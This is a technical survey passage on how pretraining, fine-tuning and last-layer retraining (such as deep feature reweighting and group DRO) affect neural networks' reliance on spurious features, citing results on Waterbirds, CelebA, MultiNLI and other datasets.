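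Warstadt and colleagues distinguish *representing* a feature from *preferring* it. To test representation, they fine-tuned each network on data where only one feature predicted the label. Performance was close to perfect for most features, even after only 1 million words of pretraining. The main exceptions were two grammatical features, one of which was whether a sentence contains an adjective. Networks pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on these. On the ambiguous tasks, which tested preference, networks pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

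They then replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples, which fit the grammatical rule and contradict the surface one. The more pretraining a network had, the fewer it needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar overtakes the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
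| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

These results fit Lovering and colleagues' account, which combines extractability with the evidence against the spurious feature. If more pretraining makes grammar easier to extract relative to surface cues, the model should need fewer counterexamples to prefer grammar. But Warstadt and colleagues didn't measure extractability. Their test of representation measures only whether fine-tuning eventually succeeds, regardless of how many examples the network needs to learn the feature. A feature that is represented but not preferred may therefore be harder to extract than its rival.

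How much pretraining it takes to produce a preference for grammar depends greatly on the competing feature, so no single figure describes it. Most of the networks followed grammar over sentence length without any counterexamples, but they strongly favoured title case over grammar. When irregular past-tense verbs competed with title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences to adopt the grammatical rule. The networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never adopted it.

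The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words also depends on one model, RoBERTa-base. Its training data included news and web text as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used for the other twelve models, so the quantity of text may not be the only cause of the difference.

It is also uncertain how far a preference for planted grammatical features carries over to ordinary language tasks. The sentences come from templates and often describe absurd events, and Warstadt and colleagues left out some linguistic features that their networks failed to learn in early trials. They note that RoBERTa-base still relies on surface rules when classifying whether one sentence follows from another. That task depends on syntax, meaning and world knowledge together, so no single planted feature is a good substitute for it.

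### Planting a shortcut before fine-tuning

Pretraining can strengthen spurious features as well as core ones. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other image tasks whose training images had no yellow squares. They then added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now misclassified.

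After linear probing, the square caused more errors than in a network pretrained on the original ImageNet, across a range of tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Other architectures were more resistant than the ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, but not under linear probing. Oddly, planting the square in more of the pretraining images made the original network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted one.

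Salman and colleagues use a linear model to explain why fine-tuning might leave such a feature unchanged. Each gradient step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the planted feature lies in a direction that no fine-tuning input contains, fine-tuning never changes its weight. In the two-feature layer, such a feature corresponds to an entry that equals zero throughout fine-tuning. The argument applies less directly to linear probing, which discards the old last layer. In linear probing, the square presumably changes entries of the representation that the new last layer uses for something else.

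One remedy is to add the feature to the fine-tuning data with no link to the label. When Salman and colleagues added yellow squares at random across the classes, full fine-tuning corrected the bias, but linear probing left some of the bias because it keeps the representation fixed.

Real biases are rarely as simple as a yellow square, so other experiments used features that occur naturally in photographs. In one, a network learned to tell cats from dogs on images where people appeared with dogs but never with cats. After fine-tuning on images of animals without people, it was still sensitive to people, whether fine-tuning had changed all of its weights or only the last layer's. In another, a network learned to classify faces as young or old from portraits in which old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. After fine-tuning on women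 only, half of them young and half old, it was still more likely to classify a man as old.

Adding men to the fine-tuning set did not remove this bias under linear probing. The main text describes a set with equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the plotted results came from a set with 20% men, so it is unclear how strong a test this was.

The experiment closest to ordinary practice left the pretraining data unchanged. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, does not. Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow disc or a fence pattern onto CIFAR-10 test images. This shifted the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet heavily towards particular classes, but hardly affected networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Standard pretraining can therefore introduce a sensitivity that the task's own data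 would not have produced. Because the researchers chose the patterns and added them to the images, the experiment gives little evidence of how often such sensitivities cause mistakes on unaltered photographs.

### How much fine-tuning data can undo

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, asked how much of an inherited bias survives when the fine-tuning data contain the feature behind it. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify gender in CelebA portraits and others to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it.

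For seven attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased of the others, but for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, it was more biased than all of them. Nothing in its pretraining had linked gender to these four attributes. Pretraining made gender available, and the correlation came from the fine-tuning data. The effect was larger when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender and when it was harder to learn than gender.

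More fine-tuning data reduced it. The choice of pretraining stopped affecting the gap at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Networks trained from scratch were less biased on small datasets but also much less accurate. With the full 130,000 images, pretraining made no difference to bias or accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky also changed the composition of the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, they started from MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, and raised the share of women among people with bags under their eyes from 20% in the training data, leaving the test data unchanged. They did this by either collecting different images or giving more weight to some of the existing ones. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A negative gap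 means more false positives for men.

| Women's share of positive training examples | New images: AUC | New images: gap | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A modest change in the data removed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, and new images worked better than reweighting. Some of the original gap came from the fine-tuning data, in which men made up 80% of the positive examples. The experiment therefore shows that better data can offset the combined bias from pretraining and fine-tuning, though the network may still retain what it learned about gender in pretraining.

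This result is more hopeful than that of Salman and colleagues. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the difference is due to frozen layers in the earlier experiments, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found that sensitivity to people, and to gender, survived full fine-tuning. In those cases the fine-tuning images contained no people, or no men, so the network couldn't learn from them that the feature was irrelevant. Wang and Russakovsky's data contained both women and men. Their remedy requires knowing which feature to balance, which is easy when the researcher planted it and much harder when it came from a pretraining set that nobody has fully examined.

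## Retraining only the last layer

When a network fails on images where the spurious feature is misleading, *last-layer retraining* helps to tell whether the core feature is missing from the representation or outweighed by the spurious one. This test, used earlier, fits a new last layer to the frozen representation. If most of the failures disappear, the representation already contained the core feature.

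That does not establish where the core feature came from. The network may have learned it in pretraining and kept it through the biased training, or it may have learned it from the biased data. Which of these happened depends on the dataset.

### Deep feature reweighting step by step

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, is last-layer retraining on group-balanced data. It has five steps:

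1. Train the network on the full, biased training set by ordinary training, without using group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Compute the representation of every image in a held-out set whose groups are known, and rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Draw a balanced subset. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
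4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on this subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

For two classes with labels *y* = ±1 and representations *z*, step 4 finds the weights *w* and offset *w*₀ that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ + *w*₀))) + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues choose its strength, λ, by fitting the layer on half of the held-out data and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the layer on all the held-out data.

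The two-feature layer shows why balance matters. DFR leaves the strengths *a* and *b* unchanged but reduces the correlation between the features from 0.9 to 0. The spurious share then changes at the rate −*b*²*v*, so if it starts at zero it stays there, however large *b* is. A ridge penalty *r* would shrink the core share to *a*²/(*a*² + *r*) but leave the spurious share at zero.

On real data, the balanced sets are small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds held-out set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has only 532 images. The representation has 2,048 entries, enough that some will match the labels by chance. The L1 penalty reduces the classifier's reliance on these entries. Without it, worst-group accuracy after DFR falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is about 85% with a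 single fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

Holding out the data also matters. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subsets from the training set instead, DFR reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and only 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already been fitted to those examples, so it represented the rare groups in them differently from new images of the same groups. A last layer fitted to the training examples therefore does less well on new images.

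### Results on four datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on two image datasets and two text datasets. In the first text dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "never". In the second, CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The image network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the text network was BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

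| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, after DFR | Average, ordinary training | Average, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gains are smaller on the text datasets, though CivilComments still improves by 14.5 points. Average accuracy falls on every dataset because the spurious feature helps on the large groups, which count most towards the average. Group balance accounts for part of the gains, as discussed below.

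A network's original worst-group accuracy is a poor predictor of the accuracy a new last layer can reach on the same representation. The Waterbirds network trained with stronger weight decay (a ridge penalty) had a worst-group accuracy of only 24.1%, and a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

A network could not have learned about birds from the balanced images alone. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds data and got 35.6%. The same experiment on CelebA gave 77.8% with only about 700 portraits, so hair colour is evidently easy to learn. CelebA is therefore a weaker test of what a representation has kept.

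### Training without exceptions

The ordinary Waterbirds training set has 240 images in which bird and background disagree, and a network might learn about birds from those. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without them. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so fully biased training had barely reduced the first network's ability to tell the birds apart.

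Grey backgrounds remove the competing feature, so this test doesn't show whether a linear layer could favour the bird when the scenery is present. In separate runs, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without the rare images, and its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 89.9% when they fitted a new last layer on balanced subsets of the original training set, each with 56 images per group. The network had not seen the rare images before, so this avoided the problem with reusing training data.

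BERT gave a similar result on CivilComments. Its training set contained only toxic comments that mentioned one of the listed groups and non-toxic comments that didn't, so mentioning a group predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, and a new last layer raised it to 66.5%, not far below the 70.1% for the network trained on all the comments.

On CelebA, the figure rose from 21.7% to 89.0%, but this is less impressive than it looks because gender alone could not separate the classes in the training data. Only blond men had been removed, which left 71,629 women who were not blond and 22,880 who were. The best strategy for a network that used only gender would be to answer "not blond" every time, which is right for about 85% of the full training set. These networks reached 95%, so they must have learned hair colour.

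### Decoding without pretraining

All of these networks started from pretrained weights. To see what a network learns from biased training alone, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on the Dominoes datasets. Each image in these datasets is two small pictures stacked vertically, like Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images. The top half shows a zero or a one and is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset.

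When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy in all three versions. Fitting a new last layer on balanced held-out images raised worst-group accuracy to 99% for the harder digits. It also worked well for the clothes but failed for the vehicles.

Retraining the last layer of the control networks, which were trained on the top halves alone, gave 92.5% for the harder digits and 92.1% for the clothes. With perfect correlation, only the network for the harder digits clearly beat its control. The clothes were decodable, but no more so than from a network that had never seen any, so that result is no evidence that biased training taught the network about clothes.

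When the halves disagreed in just 1% or 5% of the training images, the new last layer beat the control in all three versions and nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained without the top halves. This fits simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which a network began to learn the harder rule once conflicting examples made up a large enough share of the data.

The results on coloured digits show that a network can represent a feature but make little use of it in its predictions. With exceptions in 0.5% of the training images, the network scored 0.0% on its worst group, but retraining the last layer raised this to 80.4%. With exceptions in 5%, retraining raised the score from 40.8% to 91.6%.

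These results don't contradict Shah and colleagues, who measured which features networks use rather than which ones they represent. When the correlation in the vehicle images was perfect, though, the network seems never to have learned the harder feature.

### Where the core feature came from

For ordinary photographs, the most useful comparison is between networks with different training histories. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a balanced last layer on three representations from the same architecture:

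| How the representation was trained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The biased task only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, accuracy came almost entirely from pretraining. A network trained only on ImageNet came within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on Waterbirds did little better than guessing. Izmailov and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-only test and got 88.2%. In their tests, ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

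The Waterbirds results are good evidence that fine-tuning on biased data doesn't erase a core feature the model learned in pretraining. They give little evidence that a model learns such a feature from ordinary training on biased data, although Kirichenko and colleagues sometimes describe their findings that way.

On CelebA, most of the accuracy came from training on the biased task. The network trained from random weights reached 85.0%, and pretraining added only about three points. The ImageNet representation alone did worse than the network trained from scratch on about 700 balanced portraits, presumably because a network can learn ImageNet's classes with little information about hair colour. Stronger pretraining narrows this gap. Izmailov and colleagues report 88.3% for a ConvNeXt XLarge that had never trained on CelebA, against 92.2% for their best network that had.

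MultiNLI fits neither pattern. A new last layer on BERT reached 37.4% accuracy before BERT was trained on the task and 73.8% after, where guessing among the three answers gives about 33%. So the relation between two sentences could hardly be decoded from the pretrained representation. Pretraining was still necessary, because the same architecture trained from random weights reached only 45.4%. It must have supplied parts that fine-tuning could use to build the feature, much as the unit that computes |*x*| supplies part of the rule for the slabs. A linear test of the pretrained representation therefore understates what pretraining contributes.

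Izmailov and colleagues also fitted a last layer to detect the spurious feature, which was whether a negation word was present. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.9% for the network trained from random weights and 83.6% for the pretrained one. Pretraining thus made the core feature much easier to decode after fine-tuning and the spurious feature somewhat harder. Before fine-tuning, BERT's worst-group accuracy on the spurious feature was 69.9%, so the result isn't explained by BERT starting out with clear information about negation. Training on the task made both features easier to decode.

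### Comparing ordinary training with group DRO

Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious features retrain the whole network. A prominent one is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of [ average loss on group *g* + *C*/√*n*_*g* ]

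Here θ is all the network's weights, *n*_*g* is the number of training examples in group *g*, and *C* is a constant chosen by tuning. The added term guards against overfitting, since a low training loss on a small group is weak evidence that the network will do well on new examples from that group. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In practice, training keeps giving more importance to the groups with the highest loss. Unlike ordinary training, this method requires a group label for every training example.

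Izmailov and colleagues trained networks both ways and then retrained the last layer of each. They stopped group DRO when its worst-group accuracy on held-out data was highest. One of their datasets, FMOW, consists of satellite images labelled by land use, with the region of the world as the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
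|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

(They grouped the comments more coarsely than Kirichenko and colleagues did, so the CivilComments figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

Before retraining, group DRO was far ahead on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but afterwards the two methods were within two points of each other on every dataset. If group DRO had produced a representation in which the core feature was much easier to decode, it should have kept its lead. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the held-out and test images are more recent than the training images and the new layer could adapt to the change. Izmailov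 and colleagues infer that group DRO mostly finds a better last layer.

This tie is weaker evidence on Waterbirds than on CelebA and the text datasets. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet representation that both methods started from already supported 88.2%, which left them little room to differ. Training on the task improved the representation more on the other datasets.

Other training choices show the same pattern. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, but the highest after last-layer retraining. Stopping group DRO early mattered a great deal for the original network but much less for the retrained one. With ordinary training, the core feature's decodability levelled off within five passes through the data, even when the network's own worst-group accuracy later fell. The last layer may therefore come to rely more on the spurious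 feature late in training.

### A comparison of 78 pretrained models

If the training method hardly affects the representation, the choice of pretrained network should matter more. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and 40 on FMOW and on a chest X-ray dataset. The networks included older convolutional networks such as ResNets, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

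Before last-layer retraining, average accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many networks had worst-group accuracies of around 20% but very different average accuracies. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy, 51%, although its average accuracy of 95.45% was lower than the 96.2% of a ConvNeXt XLarge.

After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the original network's average accuracy on every dataset except the chest X-rays, which are discussed below. The same ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on the standard ImageNet, did best, with 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Group DRO with a ResNet-50 reaches about 91% on each. On Waterbirds, a better pretrained network therefore improved accuracy more than a specialised training method did, once both had a well-chosen last layer.

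The comparison doesn't isolate what makes a pretrained network better, because architecture, size and pretraining data varied together. Izmailov and colleagues found no clear difference between transformers and convolutional networks, but they used the same training settings throughout and note that these did not suit some of the transformers.

A cleaner test kept the architecture fixed at ResNet-50 and changed only the starting weights. One network started from random weights, one from supervised training on ImageNet, and three from training on ImageNet images without their labels, using DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. After fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, the supervised start was best overall, with the label-free methods close behind. The random start was far behind on Waterbirds and FMOW, but the gap was smaller on CelebA. Pretraining therefore doesn't need class labels to make the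 core features available. FMOW's satellite images look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, so pretraining can't simply have taught the network the relevant categories. Training on FMOW improved the representation of every network tested.

### Background and texture in ImageNet networks

Pretraining introduces its own biases, which are harder to remove by changing the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues first studied backgrounds, using ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer on the original photographs. The resulting model classified 92% of objects correctly against a black background, but only 86% when the background came from another image.

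Fitting the last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds then improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds, including paintings. The share of images whose predicted class stayed the same when only the background changed rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. Among images with mismatched backgrounds, the share that the network assigned to the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Both gains were modest. Fitting on a mixture of original and swapped images gave similar results and lost little accuracy on the original photographs.

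Texture was more stubborn. Researchers measure *shape bias* on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. It is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either. Stylised ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet repainted in the style of various artworks, provides training images whose texture says little about the class. The table compares fitting only a last layer on these images with training a whole ResNet-50 on them:

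| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New last layer on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New last layer on both sets | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network on both sets | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The last layer accounts for some of the preference for texture, but most of the gap to 81.4% remains. The frozen representation apparently lacks much of the information about shape that a network can learn when texture is useless, or holds it in a form that a linear layer can't extract. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet also changed only slightly, from 36% to 39.9%, after last-layer retraining on both sets.

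A network with a low shape bias may still represent shapes well. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network that others had trained on both sets of images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet. Earlier work had found that it transferred unusually well to outlining objects, which suggests that it had good shape features. Yet its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's. Fine-tuning had presumably restored the weight on texture, which is useful for classifying photographs.

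### The same test on unfamiliar domains

In *domain generalisation*, a network trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then classify images of a kind it has not seen, such as sketches. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) asked whether failures on the new kind of image come from the features or from the last layer.

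They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the training domains and froze its representation. Then they fitted a new last layer on images from all the domains, including the test domain but excluding the images used for testing. They call this "cheating" because images from the test domain would not be available in the real task. The new layer beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually matched a network with all its layers trained on every domain, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short.

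Rosenfeld and colleagues also gave the same advantage to a last layer trained on the pretrained representation without fine-tuning, and it did not perform well. They therefore credit the fine-tuning rather than the number of pretrained features. On Waterbirds, by contrast, the pretrained representation was nearly sufficient. The weak result without fine-tuning doesn't show that pretraining was unnecessary, because the fine-tuned networks all started from pretrained weights. Results on MultiNLI also show that pretraining can be essential even when the pretrained representation does badly on a linear test.

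Finding a good last layer without data from the new domain is much harder. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method that rescales each training domain's features to a common mean and spread, fits one linear layer to them, and applies the average rescaling to the new domain. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it scored about 3 points higher than an ordinary last layer in each style. On VLCS, another benchmark, it gained about 2 points on one domain and lost nearly 4 on another. Most of the 10 to 15 points therefore depended on having labelled examples from the new domain.

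## Where retraining the last layer falls short

DFR greatly raises worst-group accuracy, but it trains the new last layer on balanced data that the original network never had. The gain alone therefore doesn't show that biased networks already have good representations and need only a better last layer. Some representations mix the core and spurious features or express the core feature only faintly, and some tasks have no examples in which the two features disagree.

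### Why retraining helps

Earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. If so, the improvement must come from something other than balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that two known effects of long training combined to produce it.

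One effect is *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all the training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so their average would include background features, and a last layer fitted to that average would use them. The representations of held-out images would stay spread out because the network had never been fitted to those images. The other effect concerns the new last layer. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns it towards the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only those nearest examples determine the boundary, so a large group would no longer have more influence than a small one just because it has more examples.

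The evidence supported neither half of this explanation. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class averages, which should approach zero. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, this ratio fell over the first few passes through the data and then levelled off, even when training ran for more than three times the usual length. The new last layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and roughly zero on CivilComments.

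Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of the small group to the large one within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. A ratio of *r* gives a correlation of (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) between the core and spurious features, so a ratio of 0.05 gives a correlation of about 0.90, close to that in the real Waterbirds dataset, and a ratio of 1 gives a correlation of zero. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out images to the training data for the networks whose last layer was not retrained.

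Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data had the higher ratio. With the benchmarks' own group ratios and no rebalancing, it either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation. The two-feature layer predicts this, because with the same strengths *a* and *b* and the same correlation, training a new last layer is the same learning problem as training the old one. The worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary networks were also correlated, with an average above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. In one CelebA setting the average was only 0.35, so balance may not be the full explanation there.

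Some methods balance the groups without group labels. One of them, class-balanced retraining, gives each class the same total weight. On the Waterbirds training set, this would raise waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the total weight, but waterbirds on water would still outnumber them 19 to one. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the reported success of class-balanced retraining to how it was tested. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the networks used for comparison had been trained with repeated sampling of the rare class, which lowers worst-group accuracy on these datasets and left more room for improvement.

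*Automatic feature reweighting* goes further by giving held-out example *i* a weight proportional to

β_*y* exp(−γ*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class, β_*y* corrects for class size, and γ is a constant chosen by tuning. Suppose the network gave the correct class a probability of 0.95 for every waterbird on water and 0.05 for every waterbird on land. With 19 of the former for each of the latter, γ ≈ 3.3 would give the two groups equal total weight. With γ = 0, the method reduces to class-balanced retraining. It would work badly on the original training images, since a network that has memorised the exceptions assigns a high probability to the correct class for them too.

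None of this refutes the claim that the representation is good, since balanced data can't supply a missing core feature. Hill and colleagues found some support for the claim on CelebA. Giving the rare class more weight during the first stage led to very poor worst-group accuracy, but class-balanced retraining brought it back to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network, so most of the damage must have been in the last layer.

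### How much weight the rare examples need

If most of the benefit comes from balancing the data, the method of balancing matters. DFR discards examples from the larger groups. The alternative is to keep every example and multiply the loss on rare ones by a weight ρ. This weight is usually set to the ratio of the class sizes, which is right when data are unlimited. When a model has enough parameters to fit every example, weighting may have no effect. Retraining a last layer often falls between these extremes, and Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) work out the best weight for that case in *Thumb on the Scale*.

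Their model has two classes whose representations follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, and a last layer trained with squared loss. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and let δ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight that makes the error rates of the two classes equal simplifies to

ρ = (2π₋ − δ) / (2π₊ − δ)

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and δ is close to zero, this gives the usual ratio of 4. With one dimension for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the weight rises to 7, and at δ = 0.3 it is 13. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight can equalise the errors, because the rare class has too few examples for the number of dimensions.

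In the same model, weighting works better than discarding data, especially when data are scarce, because discarding leaves fewer examples per dimension. On CelebA, however, Hill and colleagues found that DFR consistently did better with discarding than with weighting, though they did not adjust the weights for dimension.

The formula also requires a number of dimensions, and the length of the representation is a poor choice. Stromberg and colleagues instead counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation. A fine-tuned ResNet-34 had only three such directions for detecting straight hair in CelebA and two for telling aeroplanes from trucks. With 20 retraining images, the corrected weight gave better worst-class accuracy than the usual ratio on both tasks.

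These tests involved rare classes, not groups defined by a spurious feature. Extending them to such groups would need care, because the directions with the most variation may leave out the core feature, as they left out the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and models learn its core feature well from ImageNet pretraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on the task of separating malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing.

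| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, originally the worst group, rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by nearly 17 points, and that group became the worst. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 13.3 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

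The patch also may not have been the main cause of the original failures, because pasting one onto a malignant lesion did not make the first network more likely to miss it. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so a general bias towards answering "benign" would explain the low scores at least as well. DFR's balanced data would correct that bias. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher on images with patches than on images without them. The new layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, and so to treat the pasted ones as a sign of cancer.

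Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image activated individual entries of the representation. Some entries responded to the lesion and others to the patch or the image border. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those on patch-only entries. But some of the remaining entries responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. If an entry added the two signals together, a linear layer could cancel the patch signal by subtracting another entry that carries only the patch. Subtraction can't recover the lesion signal from these entries, because that signal is missing from them whenever a patch is present.

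This evidence comes from a few example images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate. But it gives a concrete reason why a model might score highly after retraining and still rely somewhat on the patch.

### Core features that training leaves faint

A representation can also fail because ordinary training never strengthened the core feature enough. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a small convolutional network. The inputs contain a core feature that matches the label at a fixed rate and a spurious feature whose rate varies between data sources. In one example, the core feature matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious feature matches it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the source.

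They prove that ordinary training strengthens both features, but the spurious one gains more at every step if it is the better predictor on average. Both features are equally strong in the input, so the difference comes from predictivity rather than availability.

Chen and colleagues then ask whether a method designed to find core features can compensate for a poor initial representation. They analyse *IRMv1*, which adds a penalty when rescaling the network's output would lower the loss on any one source of data. The penalty favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. A strong penalty from the first step prevents the network from learning either feature. If the penalty is introduced after enough ordinary training, it strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if the core feature is still very weak when the penalty is introduced, the next step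 weakens it further.

Their remedy, *feature augmented training* (FeAT), repeatedly splits the training data into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong. It then trains on the wrong ones while preserving what the network learned from the others. On coloured digits, IRMv1's out-of-distribution accuracy was 59.8% with frozen features from ordinary training and 70.6% with those from FeAT, close to the 72.0% that Chen and colleagues give as the ceiling.

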